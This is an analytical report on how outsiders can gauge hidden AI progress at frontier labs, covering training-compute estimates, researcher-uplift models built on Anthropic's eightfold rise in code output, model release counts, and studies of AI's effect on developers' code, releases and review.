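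Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

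Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models is a good example of how such errors arise. Outsiders can start from the price of a model, guess the lab's profit margin and the efficiency of its chips, and from those work out how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token. A common rule of thumb then gives

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

Nesov had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of data per parameter, which comes to 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 operations.

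The new model is about 30% smaller than the old one and uses half as much data per parameter. Together these changes cut the estimate to a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less data in total. Both guesses were reasonable before the disclosure, and Nesov could not have worked out from the price which was right.

Kaplan said "most" models, so some could have used more. Nesov thinks Mythos and the Fable models may have. Before the disclosure, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 operations. Kaplan's statement isn't enough to tell how far off that guess was.

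Overestimating the computing used to train a model can make a lab look less capable than it is. If outsiders think Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that took a quarter of that, they will underrate its training methods. They will also underestimate how much computing it had left for experiments, for generating training data or for another model. Correcting the error should therefore make them think it more likely that the lab had something better in reserve.

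Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that they cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a lab could match a year-old model that took 10^26 operations with fewer than 2 × 10^25. A strong hidden model might then use too little of a lab's computing for outsiders to notice. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single training run.

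The definition of a model's training compute has also become less clear. Pretraining once made up 90–99% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but labs now rely much more on distillation, generated data and reasoning training, which official counts often leave out. A small model may seem to have needed very little compute if the count leaves out the large model whose outputs it was trained on.

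Even exact knowledge of pretraining would not be enough to rank models. Labs can measure a raw network's pretraining loss, which falls as the network gets better at predicting text. In figures reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index because of its reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. An outsider who had obtained the loss figures in early 2025 would have wrongly picked GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's strongest model.

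## How much faster does AI make a lab's own engineers and researchers?

Outsiders who suspect that AI is behind a lab's fast releases need to know how much it helps the lab's staff. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures about their own work. Most of these figures count code or hours, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to how much research gets done. Faster engineering also may not lead to more or better products.

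The most useful quantity for judging hidden progress is researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. An uplift of 2 means AI helps the lab as much as doubling the speed at which every researcher thinks, writes, codes and holds meetings.

### The labs' own figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all the code Claude wrote, and some of the rest came from automatic tools rather than people.

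A productivity gain is hard to estimate from this share. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's merged code would then have to have fallen a long way, but code can pass review and work well without mattering much.

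Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The figure is an average, so a few very heavy AI users could account for much of the rise.

One of Anthropic's examples shows why the two differ. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so Claude did a useful job that would otherwise have stayed undone, rather than saving the company four years of labour.

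OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff ran six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic and OpenAI counted different staff and different kinds of agent use, so their figures don't show that Anthropic was twice as automated.

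An hour of an agent's work doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work either. An agent may do a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on something that its user throws away. People still have to guide it. At OpenAI, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

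OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but how much that figure means depends on what counts as leading.

### What outsiders could measure in Codex

Outsiders can check some of this work because OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository. For each change merged by the 41 core contributors, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI, and took the median. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

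| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of contributor-days contained more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours. The share a year earlier was 2%, but that was only two days out of 101. The rise since late 2025 is more convincing because it is based on hundreds of days in each quarter. Still, on about 75% of days in the latest quarter, the estimated work was less than 12 hours.

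The estimates are rough. For the median change, the highest of the three models' figures was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also had to use the code's timestamps to infer when people worked, so someone who spent several days on a change but saved it all on the last day could seem to have done it in one.

Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse: how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before they had it, how much longer their current tasks would take without it, and how much the value of their work increases. The third lies between the first two. Epoch AI measured current tasks, so its result is an upper bound.

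### From eight times the code to a researcher's whole output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's eightfold rise in code. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and that the rest went on work such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. To be cautious, Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't speed up any of this other work.

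The simplest way to combine the two halves is a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use for products that need more than one input:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time before AI. With this formula, researchers who want to get as much research done as possible keep spending half their time on code however fast coding becomes. Each hour produces more code, but the extra code is worth less, and the two effects cancel out. The amount of other work therefore stays the same while code rises eightfold, and the uplift is

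U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Cobb–Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If σ is close to zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is large, researchers can easily replace one with the other.

The general version lets σ vary. Let α be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and x the number of times faster AI makes an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

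U^(σ−1) = αx^(σ−1) + 1 − α

The first term on the right comes from coding and the rest from other work, whose speed hasn't changed. Researchers now spend αx^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1) of their time on code, which is the coding term divided by the total.

The amount of code they write equals their coding speed multiplied by their coding time. Speed has risen by a factor of x, and coding time has changed from α to the new share. Multiplying these two changes together gives the rise in code output, M:

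M = x × x^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1) = x^σ / U^(σ−1)

Outsiders don't know x or σ, but Anthropic has published M. With M = 8 and α = 0.5, choosing a value for σ determines both x and U.

| σ | Coding speed-up (x) | Time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row, even though the rows represent very different workplaces. When σ is 0.5, extra code soon becomes useless without more of the other work, so researchers move most of their time away from coding. To write eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When σ is 2, researchers move most of their time into coding. A speed-up of less than five times is then enough to account for the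 eightfold increase in code, but they do much less of the other work.

This stability is partly luck. When σ is close to 1, its effect on the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4, close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output rose to 30 times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

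The estimate is much more sensitive to α. With Cobb–Douglas, the uplift would be 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50%, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, but is very unsure about it. METR (2026) worked through a more extreme case, in which AI cuts the time for some tasks by 80%. Output rises by about 17% because those tasks have a weight of only 0.11 in the total.

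If code and other work were perfect complements (σ = 0), the amount of code couldn't have risen as much as it did. Suppose each research project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and AI makes coding instantaneous. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then spend all of it on other work, so they could finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. M therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 here. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so either extra code is useful even without more of the other work, or the staff are writing a lot of code that research doesn't need.

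Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, and the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for the rest. An eightfold rise in total code then means AI makes unimportant code about 23 times faster and important code 2.8 times faster. The uplift falls to about 2.5. It lies between 2.3 and 2.7 under other splits that Kwa finds plausible.

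### Why the uplift could be below two

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, which is near the middle of that range, would reduce it to 4.4. Kwa's calculation that separates important from unimportant code then gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08.

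The timing of the rise suggests that wordiness explains only part of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Newer models would have to be far wordier than their predecessors to account for the later increase, and Kwa has heard that they are not. But researchers who produce this much code may stop reading it closely, which would let it become more bloated over time.

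People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical analysis for one check. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks", where AI saves a huge amount of time on something of modest value. The general formula partly accounts for this because each extra piece of code in it adds less value than the last, but the real decline could be steeper.

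Kwa suggests a lower limit on what such code is worth. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and someone thinks it worth an hour of their time, that hour produces what used to take 25 hours. Each of those 25 hours of work must therefore be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an ordinary hour. This limit is low, so a lot of new code could add very little to research.

The derivation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may code more because it has become more fun. Suppose that in the Cobb–Douglas case they now spend three-quarters of their time coding when half would be best. Their other work falls to half its old level, so the uplift is (8 × 0.5)^0.5 = 2, and the simple estimate of 2.83 is about 40% too high.

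These problems can add up. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, thought AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and around half of the remaining code might have very little value. That would leave a real increase of about 2.5 times, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush agreed an uplift of two was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single number.

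The simple estimate could also be too low, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic has some evidence that AI helps with this other work. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

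Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This seems a little high, given how many of the known problems would lower it, but the uplift would be well below two only if several of those problems were large. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of their new code they use.

### How far to trust the staff's own estimate

In Anthropic's poll of its research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview, well above Kwa's estimate. The question covered the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded much of the extra code that people write only because it is easy to produce. But Anthropic acknowledged that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition of the gain.

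Ryan Greenblatt set out the main reasons for doubt in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026, before Anthropic had published many details of the poll. "Four times as productive" could mean that all staff effectively work at four times the speed (researcher uplift), that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

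Having four times as many staff is worth much less than having staff who work four times as fast. More people can't start an experiment sooner if it depends on the result of another, and they also have to spend time coordinating. The same problem applies to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, because even if each agent were as good as a human colleague, using the agents would be like adding staff.

Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. Greenblatt wrote that a true figure of 4 would be a reason to expect full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and asked Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and say how seriously it took the answers.

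Surveys like this have misled people before. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

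The models have improved since that trial, and it is now harder to repeat. METR (2026) found that 30–50% of developers in a newer study were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI likely helps most with those tasks, so the newer study probably understates the gain. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

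A factor of two is much closer to Kwa's figure than to the factor of four in Anthropic's poll. But the two surveys covered different groups, and most of the workers METR surveyed didn't have Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers may have gained more than other people, but we can't tell from the poll how much more.

### Why research speeds up less than researchers do

A researcher who can write an experiment in half the time still has to run it. If the lab's chips are already busy, faster coding mostly makes the queue of experiments longer. Researchers can use some of the saved time to choose better experiments or reduce the computing power each one needs, but they can't test twice as many ideas without more chips.

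Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research on AI methods is

research speed = researcher uplift^0.55 × computing^0.45

With the same amount of computing, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes this research about 1.77 times faster. For research to go twice as fast, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

AI has a smaller effect still on how fast a lab's models improve. AI research acceleration is the rate of a lab's overall capability progress divided by its rate over an earlier period. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better methods and a third to larger training runs, and assumes that AI speeds up only the work on methods. If that work goes 2.14 times as fast, overall progress goes ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ ≈ 1.76 times as fast.

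| Source of the uplift figure | Researcher uplift | Research on methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Cobb–Douglas with eight times the code | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

So even if the staff poll were right, Anthropic's capabilities would be improving slightly less than twice as fast as before. But the exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour exponent, and with an uplift of 4, research on methods would then be 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast.

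This difference helps reconcile the high productivity figures with Anthropic's official assessments. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. In July it said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data.

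Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its overall progress in this way would require about ten times the productivity uplift it was seeing. If that uplift was 4, it would have to rise to about 40, whereas about 5.3 is enough in Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic may have been using a different model of research, or it may not have thought that the survey measured uplift in Greenblatt's sense.

Labs are also adding computing power, which speeds up research whether or not AI helps with it. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which alone would make research about 1.6 times faster each year. If computing power rose eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

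The effects of AI's help and of extra computing power are hard to separate. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company noted that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips, since they would otherwise have more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's direct help, although some of the extra chips might not have been worth buying without that help.

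## Would AI-automated engineering show in what a lab ships?

If AI makes a lab's staff faster, some of the extra work should eventually reach customers. Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued on 19 June that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, we should see labs release models, products and the software around them more and more often. He said this seemed to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI "but not for any other labs", even those that had appeared to be catching up in 2025.

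Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) had made a similar argument in February about Codex, OpenAI's line of coding models. OpenAI had released a much stronger version less than two months after the last one, and the post suggested that updates might soon be only a month apart. The release dates don't show such a trend. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list, the Codex models from September 2025 to February 2026 came 59, 6, 29 and 49 days apart, so the gap that prompted the post was longer than the two before it. The list has no later Codex models and gives general models such as GPT-6 Sol as the recommended replacements, which suggests that OpenAI merged the coding line into its main one. Someone counting only Codex releases would have thought that OpenAI had stopped improving its coding models.

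### Counting the releases

The day after Mollick's post, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the part of the claim about models. It counted the major models that five labs had publicly released since early 2023, and added up the last four quarters to get a yearly rate. In those four quarters, Anthropic released six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while the other three labs were not accelerating.

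SwiftAlerts cautioned that a rising release rate could reflect self-improvement, but also more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often. It added that other people would define "major" models differently and get slightly different counts.

The counts depend heavily on that line. The stated rule includes new flagships and major new versions but leaves out point releases. Yet OpenAI's five flagships in that year were GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, and four of those look like point releases. For Anthropic, one can get six from its *Release notes* (2026) by counting Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Fable 5, but not the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. If SwiftAlerts had left out point releases, it would have counted one release for each lab.

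The figures for the other labs have problems too. Meta's zero is wrong, because Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Google's count of four seems to include its smaller Flash models, although Anthropic's six leaves out the equivalent models. SwiftAlerts also described Google as sprinting in the second quarter of 2026, but Mollick wrote on 30 June in *The twilight of the chatbots*, on One Useful Thing, that Google had not released a new model in a while.

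The first two columns of figures in the table come from SwiftAlerts' totals. The last column is a recount for the year to 5 December 2026 that uses the labs' own dates where possible.

| Lab | Yearly average, 2023 to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 | Year to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 6 | 6–8 |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 5 | 6–9 |
| Google | 1.6 | 4 | 5–7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 2 | At least 1 |
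| Meta | 2.8 | 0 | At least 1 |

In SwiftAlerts' figures, Google's release rate rose 2.5 times, compared with 2.1 times for Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs in Mollick's claim. SwiftAlerts treated Google's rise as a lab catching up, which may be right, but release counts don't show why a lab sped up. The counts are also very small. If ten releases fell at random between two equally fast labs, one lab would get at least six of them about 75% of the time.

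The last column gives ranges because the counts depend on which models are included. Anthropic has six if only the Fable models count as flagships after June, and eight if Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also count. OpenAI has six without the three Sol models it released from September onwards, when Astra was its top line. Google has five without its Flash models. The pattern Mollick described in June had disappeared by December under any of these rules. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, an annualised pace of about 30.

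Opinion about OpenAI changed even sooner. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* said the company's release pace had fallen behind its rivals', less than three months after Mollick and SwiftAlerts had named it as one of the two labs that were speeding up. Yet the gap between Astra and its predecessor was slightly shorter than usual for an OpenAI flagship.

Official lists can miss releases. Anthropic's release notes run to 12 November 2026 but omit Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Subscribers can use the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Lists that try to include everything can overcount. For the year in which SwiftAlerts counted five OpenAI models, endoflife.date has 41, because it includes every small, chat, coding, audio and image version. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a tracker that covers many companies, has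 separate rows for "Meta" and "meta". In November 2026 the first row showed no releases in the past 90 days and the second showed seven.

### Releases times gain

Even a perfect count would leave out how much better each model is than the last. Roughly,

yearly progress = releases per year × average gain per release

so a lab that makes two releases a year, each worth 7 points on the ECI, advances 14 points. A lab that makes seven releases worth 2 points each advances just as far, although it ships 3.5 times as often.

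OpenAI's record is close to the second case, with frequent releases but ordinary progress. Its flagships gained 11.1 points in five steps between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 2.2 points a step. At more than five steps a year, that is about 12 points a year, slightly less than the 14 points a year that the best public score was gaining.

By contrast, Anthropic's faster releases in the autumn of 2026 did come with faster improvement, though over only ten weeks, which is a short time to judge by. On the company's own version of the index, its best public model gained 4.8 points in the 69 days from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, a rate of about 25 points a year. Opus 5.5 came out in between, and each of the two steps added about 2.4 points, much like OpenAI's.

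A lab can also raise its release count by dividing the same progress into smaller pieces. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by 14 points a year, and it releases its latest one every January. If it switches to a release every two months, its count rises sixfold and each release adds about 2.3 points instead of 14, but its internal models still improve at the same rate. Segreto argues in *The Release Clock* that the recent shortening of release gaps came partly from a switch like this, and that labs can discover it only once.

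Switching from the yearly schedule to the new one cuts the public model's average lag behind the internal model from 7 points to about 1.2. This gives the public a one-time gain of nearly 6 points, equal to five months of progress. While the public model is catching up, even a chart of public capability will look as if the lab has sped up.

AI's help should also have a smaller effect on the count than SwiftAlerts found. With Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, a lab progresses about 1.44 times as fast overall, so a lab that made four releases a year would make about 5.8 of the same size. The much higher figure from Anthropic's staff poll implies about seven. Even without this speedup, a lab whose releases came at random and averaged four a year would have six or more in about 21% of years. If Anthropic really tripled its rate, most of the rise probably came from something other than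 AI's help, such as smaller releases, more chips or more staff.

SwiftAlerts does give a reason to expect the fastest labs' lead to grow: their engineers use each release to build the next one sooner. It calls this "offline RSI" (recursive self-improvement) because the model stays fixed between releases and only the organisation improves.

It then cites two other developments that this argument would predict. In March 2026, a new version of FlashAttention, a program that helps AI models run efficiently, reached 71% utilisation on Nvidia's B200 chips. In June, two leading Google researchers left, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. But using chips efficiently and hiring good researchers would speed up even a lab whose engineers wrote all their code by hand, so these developments are better seen as rival explanations for fast releases than as support for the argument.

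### Products that AI built quickly

Automated engineering may show more clearly in a lab's products than in its models. An app doesn't need a pretraining run, so engineers' time is more likely to limit how soon it ships.

The best-known example is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released on 12 January 2026. It lets people without programming skills give Claude tasks involving the files on their computer. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*).

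The team built Claude Cowork in a week and a half, but that figure covers only part of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reports that, according to product manager Felix Rieseberg, the team had already made some prototypes. Claude Code also gave them a large foundation to build on. The product they finished in that time was a research preview with some rough edges, available at first only on Macs and only to subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan.

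Anthropic made Cowork generally available, on Windows as well as Macs, on 9 April, 87 days after the preview. That gap was about eight times as long as the reported build. The team added features during those months, such as scheduled tasks and control from a phone, so the gap was not just a wait for approval. Cowork is good evidence that a small team with AI can turn an idea into a usable preview very quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can finish a product in a week and a half.

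OpenAI has described a larger project that the public could not use. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and let Codex write everything in it. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code. The team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). Hundreds of OpenAI's staff had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it.

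Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and a million lines may be more than people would have needed. The team also spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI code until it automated the cleanup. But people used the product every day, so Codex had produced useful software. An outsider counting OpenAI's launches would have missed those five months of work.

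Both accounts come from companies that sell the tools they describe. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Mollick saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in Anthropic's writing on self-improvement. Labs also have little reason to publicise projects that AI slowed down.

A fuller record, Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps, shows no surge in launches to match the eightfold increase in code. The notes have entries on 14 days in the first quarter of 2026, 11 in the second and 15 in the third. Code per engineer at Anthropic rose by more than a third between the first and second quarters, but the number of days with entries fell. Counting days with entries is a crude measure, because the notes don't cover everything the company makes and an entry can be anything from a new permission setting to a whole new product.

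### What happened at ordinary firms

Researchers can study this question better outside the labs, where they have data on both the code and what became of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools.

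The study covers three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table shows the multiple by which developers' output rose at each stage. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from formula | All three generations, measured |
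|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | – | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

With all three generations of tools, developers changed 17 times as many lines and made 180% more commits, but only 30% more releases. The 30% slightly understates what the newest tools could do. Each total adds up the separate effects of the three generations, and the total for releases includes nothing for agents that work alone, which could not publish them.

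Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a formula in which each stage combines the work from the stage before with human effort that AI has not sped up. If G is how many times the earlier work has grown, their best-fitting values give

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. With 1.54 as the input, it predicts 1.30 times as many commits, and the remaining rows of the table are calculated the same way. The predictions are close to the measured values, but the fit is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose the two values to match those same five results.

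The exponents reflect an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. However large G becomes, the next stage can grow by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.6, so even unlimited code would produce a limited number of finished programs. Agents did better than the formula predicted, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. If AI takes over more of those stages, the gap between code and releases should narrow.

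The researchers also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings within three months rose from about 79% to 86%. If the number of apps doubled over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings would still have risen by about a third. Total ratings stayed flat, so any extra successes must have been small or have taken users from other apps. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them.

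Getting noticed is less of a problem for a lab than for most of these developers. OpenAI, for example, can put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users at once. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from merging 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

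The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It would probably have shrunk if people were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses bugs nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

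The study's most useful result for judging a lab is its estimate of how much of the increase came from AI. Total pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but output per developer grew only 2.09-fold, which implies that the number of active developers grew about 1.5-fold. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with those who had not, in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase per developer, a factor of about 1.43, reached everyone at once and could have come from AI, such as automatic reviewers, or from something else.

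The threefold rise in output therefore splits into three roughly equal parts: one from more developers, one from AI, and one that the researchers could not attribute to a cause. They had private logs showing who used AI and when, but an outsider who saw only the total could not have separated the three.

The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. Demirer et al. found that the effect of Claude Code on its earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models were responsible. He et al. found that gains grew as people used AI more, but AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model was released. Few non-users were left by then, so this comparison was weak. If practice matters a lot, a lab's output could keep rising for months without any improvement in the models its engineers use, and an outsider could mistake the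 rise for evidence of a better unreleased model.

### Between the code and the customer

Someone still has to decide whether new code is worth having, check that it works, make it secure and release it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

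People reviewed more in total, but the company coped mostly by moving review to automatic tools. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and many reviewers only clicked to approve. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team found that people's capacity to test the product had become the main limit, and the team passed almost all code review to other agents.

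Public code shows some of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. Human review tended to fall as the signs of automation increased. The true share is certainly higher than 17%, since much AI-written code carries no mark. The figure is also weak evidence of how much AI is used in private code, where labs do most of their important work.

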